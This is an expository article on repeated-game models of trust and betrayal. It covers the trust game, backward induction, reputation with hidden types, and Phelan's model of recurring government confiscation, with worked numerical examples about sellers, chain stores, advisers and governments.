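# Building Trust in Order to Betray It: Repeated-Game Models, Evidence and Counter-Strategies

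## The trust game and what repetition changes

In game theory, trust is a decision to rely on someone who may gain by letting you down. Suppose a seller on an online marketplace ships every order on time for a year, and her good ratings bring new customers. Then she takes payment for one last round of orders, ships nothing and disappears. Until that last month, her record was consistent both with a trader who would never cheat and with one who ships only because next month's orders are worth more to her than keeping this month's payments without shipping. Game theorists use repeated games, in which players face the same decision repeatedly, to work out when each kind of trader behaves well, when she stops, and how much her customers could have learned from the ratings.

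### A single encounter

The basic model has two players. A truster decides whether to rely on a trusted party, and the trusted party then either honours the trust or betrays it. Pei (2021), in *Trust and betrayals*, gives this game a convenient set of payoffs:

| Outcome | Truster gets | Trusted party gets |
|---|---|---|
| No trust | 0 | 0 |
| Trust, honoured | b | 1 − θ |
| Trust, betrayed | −c | 1 |

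Both b and c are positive. The number θ (theta) is the cost of honouring, which is what the trusted party gives up by honouring trust instead of betraying it. For the seller, it is roughly the cost of the goods and postage as a share of the price. Pei keeps θ between 0 and 1, so that the seller is better off making an honest sale than no sale.

Suppose the customer and seller meet only once and nobody else will learn what happened. Once paid, the seller gets 1 by betraying and 1 − θ by honouring the deal, so she betrays. The customer can predict this and keeps the money, because paying would yield −c and not paying yields 0. Both end with nothing, although an honest sale would have given the customer b and the seller 1 − θ.

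Raub, Frey and Buskens (2014), in *Strategic Network Formation, Games on Networks, and Trust*, show that refusal is the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. It is subgame perfect if this also holds from every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach. A seller's promise to ship fails that test because she would not want to keep it once the customer had paid.

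A customer may be unsure what the seller will do. If he believes she will honour his trust with probability p, relying on her brings him pb − (1 − p)c on average. This is at least zero when p is at least c/(b + c), the trust cutoff. With b = 1 and c = 3, the cutoff is 0.75, so a customer who stands to lose three times what he might gain needs to be at least 75% sure that she will honour his trust.

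The sociologist Coleman (1982), in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, reached the same rule by treating trust as a bet. In one of his examples, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, to say that an Amsterdam yard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. Within minutes the manager had arranged the payment, with no contract signed. He knew exactly how much the bank could lose and had a vaguer idea of the gain, which was future business. If that business had been worth £10,000 (an invented figure), the cutoff for the chance of repayment would have been about 95 per cent. That chance was the main unknown, which is how Coleman explains why bankers want so much information. A truster looks for facts that will move his estimate well above or below the cutoff.

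### Repetition without a known end

Now suppose the seller trades every month. In Pei's version, each customer buys only once but sees everything that happened before. Assume that customers buy until she betrays one of them, after which nobody buys from her again. Game theorists call this a trigger or grim strategy.

Whether it keeps her honest depends on how much the future matters to her. Let δ (delta), the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period, a number between 0 and 1. If she honours trust for ever, she earns

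(1 − θ) + δ(1 − θ) + δ²(1 − θ) + … = (1 − θ)/(1 − δ).

If she betrays now, she earns 1 and then nothing. Honouring is at least as good when (1 − θ)/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which simplifies to

δ ≥ θ.

Delaying the betrayal does not help her, since she would face the same comparison in any later month. If θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, a lifetime of honest sales is worth 5 to her and a betrayal is worth 1, so she ships. At δ = 0.4 the honest lifetime is worth only 0.83, so she keeps the money without shipping.

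Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, derives the same inequality from a seller's cost of effort. Raub and colleagues give a general form, which they trace to the economist David Kreps, that divides the gain from one betrayal by everything the trusted party loses when trust ends. They also point out that the truster's own stakes, b and c, do not appear in the condition, although in experiments people's willingness to trust does vary with what they could win or lose.

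The discount factor δ reflects both the seller's patience and the chance that the relationship will end. If the business has a 5 per cent chance of closing each month for reasons outside the seller's control, next month's profit is worth 5 per cent less to her for that reason alone. Raub and colleagues interpret δ entirely as the probability of another round.

A higher price can keep a less patient seller honest. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, restates a model of product quality by Klein and Leffler in which a firm makes good products only if they sell for at least (1 + r) times their cost, where r is the interest rate per period. This is the condition δ ≥ θ again, with θ as cost divided by price and δ as 1/(1 + r). If customers bargain the price down to cost, the seller no longer has a profit to lose by cheating them.

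A permanent boycott is the harshest penalty customers have, so if it cannot keep the seller honest, no milder one will. Shorter boycotts work only if she is more patient. At θ = 0.5, a two-month boycott works only if δ is at least 0.62, and a one-month boycott never works. Milder penalties still have an advantage, which Cabral illustrates with products that sometimes break even though the seller took every care. Under the grim rule, a single accident ends an honest business. The rule also makes honesty less attractive beforehand, because good conduct no longer guarantees future sales. If one honest sale in ten looks like a betrayal, the minimum δ needed to keep the seller honest at θ = 0.5 rises from 0.5 to about 0.56.

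Whether trust holds also depends on who hears about a betrayal. Raub and colleagues compare a trusted party who deals with two separate trusters in every round with one whose two trusters tell each other everything. In the connected case, cheating one truster loses both, and the threshold falls from θ to θ/(2 − θ). For θ = 0.5, it falls to a third. A seller who can come back under a new name escapes the penalty. Cabral shows that the honest equilibrium then survives only if establishing a new name costs more than θ/δ in the notation used here.

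When δ exceeds θ, fear of losing trust is enough to support honest trade but does not guarantee it. There is also an equilibrium in which customers never buy and the seller would always cheat if they did. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any pattern of play. Rasmusen gives the example of a seller who switches erratically between good and bad quality.

### A known last period

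Everything so far relied on there always being a next month to lose. Suppose instead that the seller and all her customers know she will close after month 12. In month 12 she has no future sales to protect, so she would betray her customers, and they refuse to buy. Since no one will buy in month 12 however she behaves in month 11, she would betray them in month 11 too, and they refuse then as well. The same reasoning applies to month 10 and each month before it, so nobody buys even in month 1. This argument is called backward induction, and it gives the same result if the known end comes after a thousand months instead of twelve.

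Rasmusen presents the argument through the Chainstore Paradox, from Reinhard Selten's 1978 paper. A chain with shops in 20 towns wants to scare off competitors by fighting the first one to appear. It has no reason to fight in the last town, so it has none in the town before, and so on back to the first, so it fights nowhere. The result seems paradoxical because people expect a fierce reaction to the first rival to deter the other nineteen.

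Unravelling requires a latest possible end date that everyone knows. A seller who has the same small chance of closing each month has no such date, and after five years of trading her prospects are the same as on the first day. A seller who is certain to close within two years does have a latest date, even if nobody knows exactly when she will close, and Rasmusen treats her case as a finite game. Unravelling also requires customers to be certain that she would cheat if cheating were profitable. Raub and colleagues note that a small doubt about this can restore considerable trust, even when the end date is fixed.

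The vanishing seller falls between these cases. If she alone knew that month 13 would be her last, her δ had already dropped to zero while her customers still assumed that the prospect of next month's orders restrained her.

### Hidden types and what a record can teach

To model such doubts, game theorists give each player a type, meaning private characteristics that others can only infer from behaviour. Here the seller can be one of two types. The honest type always honours trust, because she has no wish or no opportunity to betray it. The tempted type would gain immediately from betrayal and honours trust only when expected future gains make it worthwhile. The seller's reputation, written μ (mu), is the probability customers assign to her being the honest type.

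Customers revise μ by Bayes' rule. After an honoured sale, the new μ is the probability that the seller is honest and honours, divided by the probability that a seller of either type honours. Suppose μ starts at 0.5 and the tempted type honours half the time. The honest type contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and the tempted type 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so an honoured sale raises μ to 0.5/0.75, or two-thirds. A betrayal lowers μ to zero, because the honest type never betrays.

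Honouring half the time is a mixed strategy, a choice among actions at random with set probabilities. The example with the cutoff at 0.75 shows why such strategies recur. If customers expected the tempted type to betray for certain this month, their chance of being honoured would be only 0.5 and none of them would buy. If they expected her to honour for certain, they would all buy, and she might then prefer to cheat them. When she honours half the time, their chance of being honoured is exactly 0.75 and they are indifferent between buying and not buying. She will randomise only if she is indifferent too, which requires her gain from betraying today to equal what she loses later. A better reputation lets her betray more often. At μ = two-thirds, she could honour as little as a quarter of the time and still leave customers at the cutoff.

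### Three reasons for a clean record

Economists have long distinguished two ideas that everyday speech treats as one. Cabral uses "trust" for expecting someone to do something and "reputation" for believing someone to be something. Rasmusen similarly separates a firm that makes good products for fear of losing its customers from one that would make them even if it would suffer nothing for making bad ones. Neither distinction isolates the seller who behaves well so that she can betray later. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) centres on that possibility, modelling a person who must decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. The other party becomes credible by providing reliable service often enough, and in some situations then does best to use that credibility to betray the person who trusts them.

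Put three sellers side by side, each with δ = 0.9. One is honest and ships whatever the arithmetic says.

Another seller is tempted (θ = 0.5) and has no plan to leave. She ships because honest trade is worth 5 to her and betrayal 1. Her customers get honest trade, but only while those values hold. Cabral uses a model of lending to show how easily such values can shift. Repayment is harder to sustain when returns on a borrower's projects fluctuate than when they are steady at the same average, because the borrower weighs running off with the money separately in each bad period.

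The last seller has the same costs but secretly plans to leave on a set date. Shipping for twelve months and cheating in the thirteenth is worth about 3.9 to her, compared with 1 for cheating in the first. Her year of good service is part of the betrayal, because without it no buyers would pay her in month 13. It may also increase what she gains by cheating. If a spotless record brings her ten times the usual orders in one month, cheating yields 10, while filling the orders yields 5 that month and 4.5 from all the ordinary months after it. She would then cheat even if she had no other reason to leave.

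For twelve months all three sellers behave the same way, which game theorists call pooling. If the tempted types are certain to honour, Bayes' rule gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5), so μ stays at 0.5 whether customers have seen one clean month or a hundred. A clean record does rule out sellers who would have cheated by now, such as one with θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.4. But it cannot distinguish between sellers who would all have behaved well so far, whatever their reasons, and a longer record does not help until it includes a month in which they would act differently.

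It was also reasonable for the early customers to buy, since the seller honoured their trust and they would have been right to expect her to. The loss falls on whoever still relies on her when her reasons for honesty run out, so it helps a truster to estimate when that will happen.

Mathematical models give exact results for the payoffs and beliefs that the modeller chooses. Computer simulations test rules for scoring trust against programmed cheats. In laboratory experiments, people play the game for money, with payoffs the experimenter controls. Records from markets and software projects document betrayals with real stakes, but observers usually have to guess the motive.

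## Theory: honest behaviour until the end is near

If everyone knows when a seller will close and is certain that she would cheat if it paid, backward induction implies that she will have no customers. In 1982 four economists published three papers between them on what happens when people are less certain of a player's motives. They found that even a very small doubt can restore most of the behaviour that a known end rules out. In the trust game, the size of the doubt also roughly determines when a tempted seller stops being honest.

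### A chain store that might enjoy fighting

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) modifies Selten's chain-store game, in which a chain faces one possible rival in each town. The chain loses 1 if it fights a rival, gets 0 if it gives way, and gets more than 1 if the rival stays away. A rival gains by entering if the chain gives way and loses if it fights. The paper adds only the assumption that rivals assign a small probability to the chain being "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to giving way. An ordinary "weak" chain can then fight early rivals to pass for a strong one.

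Suppose a rival gains as much from a peaceful entry as it loses from a fight, and sees a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is strong. Kreps and Wilson show that the rival stays out whenever more than ten towns remain, because even a weak chain would fight to protect its reputation. A chain with 20 towns would therefore meet no challenge in the first ten.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reached the same conclusion by assuming a different doubt. In their model, rivals suspect that they may have misunderstood the firm and that it routinely fights every entrant. Suppose each rival would earn 1 if it entered peacefully, nothing if the firm attacked, and at least 0.75 elsewhere. However many markets the firm has, if it always fights, it would then meet at most four entrants if the initial suspicion were about one in a thousand, and at most 14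 if it were one in a billion.

A chain store with a fearsome reputation may go for years without having to fight, but a seller in the trust game has to choose between shipping and cheating every time a customer pays her. Each purchase therefore produces evidence about her, while a refusal to buy produces none.

### Working back from the last period

In the running example, b = c = 1, so the trust cutoff is 1/2. The seller may be honest or tempted, with θ below δ. As before, each customer sees all earlier sales. Let n be the number of periods left, including the current one.

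With n = 1, the tempted type has no future sales to protect and betrays. Only the honest type would ship, so the last customer buys if μ is at least 1/2.

One period earlier, at n = 2, the tempted type has to randomise if μ is below 1/2. If customers expected her to ship for certain, they would learn nothing from a clean sale, μ would stay below 1/2 and the last customer would refuse to buy. The tempted type would then give up θ by shipping and get nothing in return, so she would rather cheat. If customers expected her to cheat for certain, a clean sale would prove that the seller was honest, and the last customer would be sure to buy. The tempted type would then do better to ship now and cheat next time, which is worth 1 − θ + δ to her, against 1 for cheating now.

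She must ship with exactly the probability that makes an honest sale raise her reputation μ to 1/2, where the last customer is willing either to buy or to refuse. By Bayes' rule, the new reputation equals μ divided by the overall chance of an honest sale across both types of seller. If the new reputation is 1/2, that chance is 2μ. The customer with two periods left buys only if the chance is at least 1/2, which requires μ to be at least 1/4.

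The same step works for any n. A clean sale has to bring the reputation up to (1/2)^(n−1), the level that the next customer requires. This makes the overall chance of an honest sale μ/(1/2)^(n−1), which is at least 1/2 when

μ ≥ (1/2)^n.

Each additional period halves the reputation the seller needs. The next customer will buy after a clean sale and refuse after a betrayal if μ is already above the level he requires. The tempted type then ships for certain, because next period's chance to cheat is worth δ to her today and shipping costs only θ.

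Kreps and Wilson call a solution of this kind a sequential equilibrium. Every player's plan must be the best available from each point onwards, given that player's beliefs, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. They prove that the solution to their own game is essentially the only sequential equilibrium in which giving way never improves the chain's reputation.

### Ten periods with a reputation of 0.1

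Suppose the seller will trade for ten periods and customers start with μ = 0.1. The table gives the equilibrium as long as she has never cheated and no customer has refused.

| Period | Reputation needed | Actual reputation | Tempted type ships with probability | Overall chance of an honest sale | Customer buys with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0.001 rising to 0.031 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
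| 7 | 0.0625 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.43 | 0.5 | θ/δ |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.5 | θ/δ |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | θ/δ |

For six periods the tempted type behaves exactly like the honest one. Customers learn nothing about her, but they buy because they can work out that cheating would not yet be profitable. In period 7 her reputation is only 0.1, and the next customer will require 0.125, so she ships with probability 7/9, or about 0.78. Including the honest type, the probability of an honest sale is 0.1 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.8, so the period 7 customer still buys for certain. A clean sale then raises her reputation μ to 0.1/0.8 = 0.125.

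From period 8 customers have to randomise too, because otherwise the tempted type would not be willing to. If the period 8 customer were certain to buy after a clean sale, she would strictly prefer to ship in period 7. If he were certain to refuse, she would strictly prefer to cheat. Let q be the probability that he buys. Once he has paid, her position is worth 1, which she could take at once by cheating. If he refuses, her position is worth nothing: her reputation stays at 0.125, the period 9 customer needs 0.25, and nobody buys again. She is therefore indifferent in period 7 when

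1 = (1 − θ) + δq, which gives q = θ/δ.

The same calculation gives the same q in periods 9 and 10. The overall chance of an honest sale is exactly 1/2 in those periods, so customers are indifferent and can pick this probability.

Few shoppers choose at random, and the model does not require them to. Milgrom and Roberts give every rival a private alternative, better for some than for others, so each rival makes a definite choice. If customers also differ in what else they could do with their money, each can know exactly what he will do, while the seller, who cannot see their alternatives, can only treat each choice as a matter of probability.

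### When the betrayal comes

A tempted seller in this equilibrium betrays at most once, since a single betrayal reduces μ to zero. With θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, she rarely waits until the final period to do it. Customers buy with probability 0.56 from period 8 onwards, and she cheats in period 7 with probability 22 per cent, in period 8 with 25 per cent, in period 9 with 7 per cent and in period 10 with 2 per cent. In the remaining 44 per cent of cases, a customer refuses to buy before she has cheated anyone, and trade stops.

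The honest seller suffers from the same suspicion. Although she always ships, she has only a 17 per cent chance of finding a buyer in all of the last three periods. Customers as a group still do well, gaining 1 in each of the first six periods and an average of 0.6 in the seventh, then breaking even. With no doubt about the seller, they would gain nothing.

The tempted type is certain to wait until the last period to cheat only if customers' confidence is already high. If μ starts at 0.6, it exceeds the reputation that even the last customer requires, so she ships in periods 1 to 9 and cheats in period 10 for certain. With a lower starting reputation, she may cheat earlier. At 0.01, she is certain to ship only in the first three periods. When she may start cheating depends on the number of periods left, so lengthening the relationship adds honest periods at the beginning and leaves the final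 stretch unchanged. Over 1,000 periods, a starting reputation of 0.001 keeps her honest for the first 990.

The customers' stakes also matter here, although they made no difference in the endless game. If customers stand to lose three times what they could gain, the cutoff rises to 0.75 and the required reputation becomes 0.75^n. If its reputation starts at 0.1, the tempted type then begins to randomise when nine periods are left instead of four.

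As long as θ, the seller's temptation, stays below δ, raising it makes customers more likely to buy in the final stretch, because q = θ/δ. A seller who gives up more by shipping needs a better chance of future custom to be willing to ship. The first possible betrayal does not come any earlier. Many readers will doubt that real customers respond this way, and the laboratory experiments described later test whether they do.

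If θ is above δ, a future sale is worth less to the tempted type than what she gives up by shipping, so she cheats the first customer who trusts her. At a reputation of 0.1, no customer would trust her. Kreps and Wilson find the same threshold in the chain-store game, where a chain that cares too little about the future gives way to its first challenger.

### When both sides could cheat

Only one side can gain by cheating in the trust game, but in a prisoner's dilemma each player does better in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, asked whether a small doubt about one player could sustain cooperation there too. Each player gets 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. One player, Row, might be able to play only tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and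 then copies the other player's previous move. Otherwise he is an ordinary calculating player.

If a calculating Row ever defects when tit-for-tat would have cooperated, he reveals that he is not playing tit-for-tat. By backward induction, both players then defect in every remaining round and score zero, so Row gains once at most. If he keeps up the imitation, his opponent continues to think that he may be playing tit-for-tat. An opponent who gives this a probability of 10 per cent can secure about 0.1 per remaining round, minus a fixed amount overall, by cooperating until Row defects. Because Row copies his opponent's moves, his total always stays within a fixed amount of his opponent's. With enough rounds left, he therefore gains more by continuing the imitation than by defecting once.

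If a lone defector gets 1.5 and the player he exploits gets −1, the formula of Kreps and colleagues guarantees that Row imitates tit-for-tat whenever more than 72 rounds remain, which means the first 928 rounds of a 1,000-round game. They warn that their bounds are loose, and cooperation may well last much longer. Unlike the analysis of the trust game, their proof does not show when the first betrayal happens, because it does not work out how the players behave near the end.

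The kind of doubt also matters more here than in the trust game. Suppose one player might enjoy cooperating with someone who cooperates in return, but everyone knows the other is an ordinary defector. Kreps and colleagues show that both then defect throughout. The ordinary defector will defect in the last round, and someone who enjoys only mutual cooperation has no reason to cooperate alone, so cooperation unravels as before. Doubts about both players' payoffs can support cooperation, but equilibria without it remain possible. In the trust game, doubt about the seller alone is enough because the customer only decides whether to buy and has nothing to gain by cheating the seller.

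If players can commit to a plan in advance, betrayal may come in the last round. Rasmusen (2006), in *Reputation and Repeated Games*, describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the first player commits to cooperating until the second defects. The second then commits to cooperating until the last round and defecting there. The first player accepts this one loss because, if they planned to defect earlier, the second would plan to defect earlier too.

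### An adviser who may be an enemy

The tempted seller prefers honest trade to no trade. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* examines a more hostile relationship, in which the truster relies on an adviser who may be a friend who shares the truster's aims or an enemy with opposite aims. Some decisions matter more than others.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows when an enemy benefits from acting like a friend. Let x be the importance of a decision. If the truster follows true advice, he gains x and the enemy loses x. If he follows a lie, the enemy gains x and he loses x. If he ignores the advice, both get zero. Telling the truth is now worse for the enemy than having no influence, which corresponds to θ = 2 in the running example. If every decision mattered equally, an enemy would lie the first time the truster listened, because telling the truth would leave the enemy 2x worse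 off today than lying, in return for at most one later lie worth x.

This changes when decisions vary in importance. Suppose a decision of importance 1 is followed by one of importance 10, with δ = 0.9. An enemy who lies about the first decision gets 1, and the truster never listens again. An enemy who tells the truth about the first and lies about the second gets −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. If the truster initially believes there is a 60 per cent chance that the adviser is a friend, he follows the advice both times, and an enemy tells the truth once and then lies.

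When the truster starts out believing there is a 40 per cent chance that the adviser is a friend, an enemy has to raise that belief before he will follow its advice on the important decision. If the enemy always told the truth about the small decision, his belief would stay at 40 per cent and he would ignore the later advice. In equilibrium the enemy tells the truth about the small decision with probability 2/3. Because it sometimes lies, true advice raises the truster's belief to exactly 50 per cent. He then follows the advice on the important decision with probability 2/9, which makes the enemy indifferent between lying and telling the truth about the small one.

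With a longer series of decisions, let V be the value to the enemy of keeping its influence from the next decision onwards. True advice now is worth −x + δV and a lie is worth x, so the enemy lies as soon as

x > δV/2.

Suppose nine decisions in ten have importance 1 and one in ten has importance 50, arriving in random order with no fixed end. If the truster already believes the adviser is a friend with probability at least one-half, V is about 21.6 and the threshold is about 9.7. An enemy therefore gives true advice on every small matter and lies on the first large one, which comes after nine small ones on average. A friend would have the same record on small matters, but a single piece of true advice on a large matter would show that the adviser is a friend.

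This fits Sobel's condition that people become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. Sobel also uses the theory to explain long-term arrangements without binding contracts, because only actions reveal reliability and so a partner with a proven record is worth keeping. The truster in these examples cannot choose how much to stake or when. A truster with that choice would have a defence, described in the section on small stakes.

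### If the end is uncertain

If the seller in the ten-period example also had a 5 per cent chance each period of having to close early, but still could not continue beyond period 10, her effective δ would fall from 0.9 to 0.855. Customers in the final stretch would buy with probability 0.58 instead of 0.56. Nothing else would change. She would still start to randomise in period 7, because the required reputations depend on the greatest number of periods that could remain. If there were no last possible period, there would be no final stretch, and the game would be the endless one described in the previous section.

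Players can also be unsure what the others know about when the game will end. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible, even if the players have no doubt about each other's motives.

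In the ten-period equilibrium, customers protect themselves in the final stretch by sometimes refusing to buy. They can do this only because they know when that stretch begins, so customers of a seller who vanishes without warning can't protect themselves this way.

### If nobody could be honest

If μ is exactly zero, cooperation again unravels completely, however long the relationship. A tempted seller with 1,000 periods ahead of her then makes no sales, whereas if μ is one in a million, she is certain to ship in each of the first 980. Kreps and Wilson point out the same jump in the chain-store game. As the number of towns grows, the chain's average profit per town approaches its full monopoly profit if there is any doubt about the chain's type, but stays at zero if there is none.

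Milgrom and Roberts show that the unravelling result is even more fragile than this suggests. Their example has one firm, two rivals arriving in turn, and three equally likely situations. In the first, the firm always fights. In the second, it dislikes fighting, but the later rival cannot rule out that it always fights. In the third, it dislikes fighting and both rivals know it. The firm cannot tell the second situation from the third. Fighting the first rival lowers its payoff by 0.2 and has an even chance of keeping out the later one, which would raise its payoff by 1, so fighting gains it 0.3 on average. The firm would therefore fight, so the first rival stays away even when all three firms know that the firm dislikes fighting. By the same reasoning, a seller might ship to customers who all know that she is tempted, as long as she is unsure whether they know.

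The sensitivity also weakens the theory's power to predict. Kreps and Wilson suspected, but had not proved, that a modeller could obtain almost any result by choosing the small doubt cleverly. Choosing it well is a matter of judgement, and they wrote that "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this." In Milgrom and Roberts's model, however, the equilibrium keeps its general shape even if the firm's rivals also suspect that it fights only until a set number of markets remain, provided they still give some probability to a firm that always fights. For trust, the result is most convincing where people have a real reason to think that some sellers would never cheat.

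### If customers misjudge how common honesty is

So far μ has been both the share of sellers customers believe are honest and the true share. Suppose instead that customers believe the share is 0.1 but no seller is honest, and that tempted sellers know what customers believe. The mistake does not hurt customers in periods 1 to 6, because a tempted seller ships anyway. In period 7 she ships 78 per cent of the time, so buying is still worthwhile. Customers lose only in the last three periods. With θ = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, they gain about 6.4 in total over the ten periods. If everyone had known that no seller was honest, customers would have gained nothing.

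A larger mistake can cause customers in the last period a large loss. If customers believe that 60 per cent of sellers are honest and the true figure is 10 per cent, they are right to buy in the first nine periods. In the tenth they expect to gain 0.2 on average but lose 0.8, because nine sellers in ten cheat them. They could not have corrected their belief earlier, because both types of seller shipped every time in the first nine periods.

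Too much suspicion can prevent any trade. With ten periods left, customers buy only if they believe that at least one in 1,024 sellers is honest. If they believe the share is one in 2,000, the first customer refuses. The true share may be far higher, but customers can't learn this without sales. Each later customer requires the seller to have a better reputation than the one before did, but sees the same empty record, so none of them buys.

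## Theory: betrayal that recurs

In the hidden-type models described so far, a seller betrays at most once, because her type never changes and customers see exactly what she does. But governments borrow again after defaulting, and stock tipsters keep followers after bad tips. Economists have explained this by dropping one of these two assumptions. In some models, someone else may have taken over unnoticed, so an old betrayal is weaker evidence about whoever is in charge now. In others, customers cannot see exactly what the seller does, and honest conduct sometimes turns out badly, so a bad outcome does not prove betrayal.

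### A government that may have changed

Phelan (2006), in *Public trust and government betrayal*, studies households that decide each period whether to produce goods their government could seize. An honest government cannot confiscate and always takes a fixed tax. A tempted government can either take the same tax or confiscate everything. Compared with producing nothing, producing leaves households better off if the government takes only the tax and worse off if it confiscates. Households see what the government does but not which type it is.

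This is the trust game with many trusters. Households trust by producing, and the government honours that trust by taxing or betrays it by confiscating. θ is the share of output that the government gives up by taxing. The government's gains and losses are proportional to the share of households that produce, and no single household is large enough to influence the government.

Phelan then adds a small chance, at the start of each period, that a tempted government becomes honest or an honest one becomes tempted. Households are not told when this happens. The same kind of hidden change would occur if power shifted between factions inside a ministry, or if a shop were sold but kept its old name.

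Without replacement, a tempted government that is patient enough taxes honestly for ever, like the seller in the endless game. Households produce even if they think the chance of an honest government is one in a million. Phelan shows that any chance of replacement rules out this outcome in a Markov perfect equilibrium, where both sides base their decisions only on the government's current reputation μ.

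Tempted governments would not always tax honestly. If they did, households would produce regardless of what they believed about the government's type, even in the period after a confiscation. Confiscating would then have no later consequences for the government, so it would confiscate.

Tempted governments would not always confiscate. If they did, households would be almost sure after a confiscation that the same type was still in power, and they would produce nothing. With nothing to seize, the government would lose nothing by holding back. Because only an honest government would be expected to hold back, households would conclude that one had taken over, and they would all produce in the next period, so the tempted government would hold back.

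Since neither pattern can last, a tempted government must randomise at some reputations. Phelan proves that there is exactly one Markov perfect equilibrium, in which the government randomises for a set number of periods after each betrayal.

### Recovering from a betrayal

Suppose the trust cutoff is 0.5 and each type has a 2 per cent chance of replacement each period. After a confiscation, households know that the last government was tempted, so μ is 0.02, the chance that an honest one has just replaced it.

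While μ is below the cutoff, the tempted government confiscates just often enough to make the overall chance of honest taxation 0.5, which leaves households indifferent between producing and not producing. By Bayes' rule, a clean period then raises μ to μ/0.5, or 2μ. Allowing for another possible replacement, households start the next period with

0.98 × 2μ + 0.02 × (1 − 2μ) = 1.92μ + 0.02.

Applying this repeatedly gives the reputations in the table. The last column also requires values for θ and δ, here 0.5 and 0.9.

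| Clean periods since the last betrayal | Reputation | Tempted type betrays with probability | Overall chance of betrayal | Share of households that trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.274 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.545 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 5 or more | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |

After four periods without confiscation, μ is above the cutoff. All households now produce, although they know that a tempted government would certainly confiscate. If the government does not confiscate in that period either, it must be honest, and μ is then 0.98 instead of 1 only because a new government may replace it.

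With a reputation of 0.6, the seller in the ten-period example waited until the last period to cheat, but Phelan's tempted government would confiscate immediately. If the seller had cheated early, she would have lost all her future business, but the government loses part of its support for a few periods and can then start again.

### Why trust returns a little at a time

When the government's reputation is 0.02, households are almost certain that it is tempted, yet 46 per cent of them produce. They rely on its desire to regain their trust, which restrains it about half the time.

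Trust can't return all at once, because the temptation to confiscate grows with it. When 46 per cent of households produce, the government gains 0.23 more by confiscating than by taxing, so it is indifferent only if taxing now brings a future gain worth 0.23 today. If it taxes now, 72 per cent of households produce next period instead of 46 per cent. That difference of 0.26 is worth 0.23 today, after allowing for δ and the 2 per cent chance that this government will no longer be there. With 72 per cent producing, the temptation rises to 0.36, so the reward must rise too, and 87 per cent produce after a second period without confiscation.

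Eventually the reward for restraint falls below the gain from confiscating. When everyone produces, confiscating gains the government 0.5. Another period without confiscation would keep production at 100 per cent instead of letting it fall to 46, but that is worth only 0.48 today, so the tempted government takes everything.

The government's patience and its temptation affect only the last column of the table. With δ = 0.4, at which the seller in the endless game cheated at once, the betrayal probabilities are unchanged, but only 12 per cent of households produce after a confiscation. A larger θ also reduces that share. In the ten-period game, customers were more willing to buy from a more tempted seller in the final periods, so the two models make opposite predictions about how temptation affects trust when μ is low.

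### How often betrayal comes back

The chance of four clean periods in a row after a betrayal is one in sixteen, so fifteen betrayals in sixteen come within four periods of the one before. The chance of five clean periods in a row is about 3 per cent. A country that gets that far goes 50 periods, on average, before the next confiscation. Over a very long history, the government confiscates in about 27 per cent of periods, and these betrayals occur in tight clusters separated by long calm stretches.

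A betrayal after a long calm arises differently from one during the recovery. During the recovery, a tempted government may hold back for a few periods and then exploit the trust it has gained. After five clean periods, any government that confiscates must have become tempted at the start of the same period it confiscates, because otherwise it would have confiscated earlier. It exploits a reputation that its honest predecessor earned, like someone who buys a well-reviewed shop and cheats its customers in the first week.

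Phelan argues that the equilibrium loosely fits three features of real governments: those that break promises do so erratically, trust recovers slowly afterwards, and a recent betrayal makes another more likely. The paper does not test this against data. Phelan also notes that trust sometimes falls before any betrayal, which does not happen in the model. He conjectures that households see a fiscal crisis and expect it to make confiscation more tempting. The model excludes this possibility because it holds the value of revenue constant.

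Recovery takes longer when replacement is rarer, but not in proportion. If the chance of replacement is one in a thousand each way, full trust returns after eight clean periods instead of four, and if it is one in a million, after 18. Phelan also considers what happens as tempted governments become ever less likely to turn honest. Households are then almost certain, almost all the time, that they face a tempted government, but the share that produces after a betrayal approaches 44 per cent in the example. If a change of type were impossible and everyone knew the government was tempted, no household would produce in the Markov equilibrium. Tiny doubts produced the same kind of jump in the chain-store game.

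### Boycotts of a fixed length

Recurring betrayal depends on the assumption that households respond only to the government's current reputation. Phelan shows that if households also keep count of time, they can hold a tempted government to honest taxation. After a confiscation, nobody produces for a fixed number of periods. Everyone then produces again, whatever the government did during the boycott, and another confiscation starts a new one.

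In the worked example, the boycott lasts three periods. A tempted government that everyone trusts gets 4.24 if it taxes honestly for as long as it survives, and 3.56 if it confiscates and waits out the boycott, so it taxes honestly. Confiscations happen only during boycotts, when there is nothing to take.

Which equilibrium is more plausible depends on the trusters. A boycott works only if everyone stops and resumes at the same time, even though the resumption date does not depend on the government's likely type. A trade association or a syndicate of lenders might manage that. Scattered households who form their own opinions from the news seem closer to the Markov case, in which each needs only an estimate of the chance of being betrayed now.

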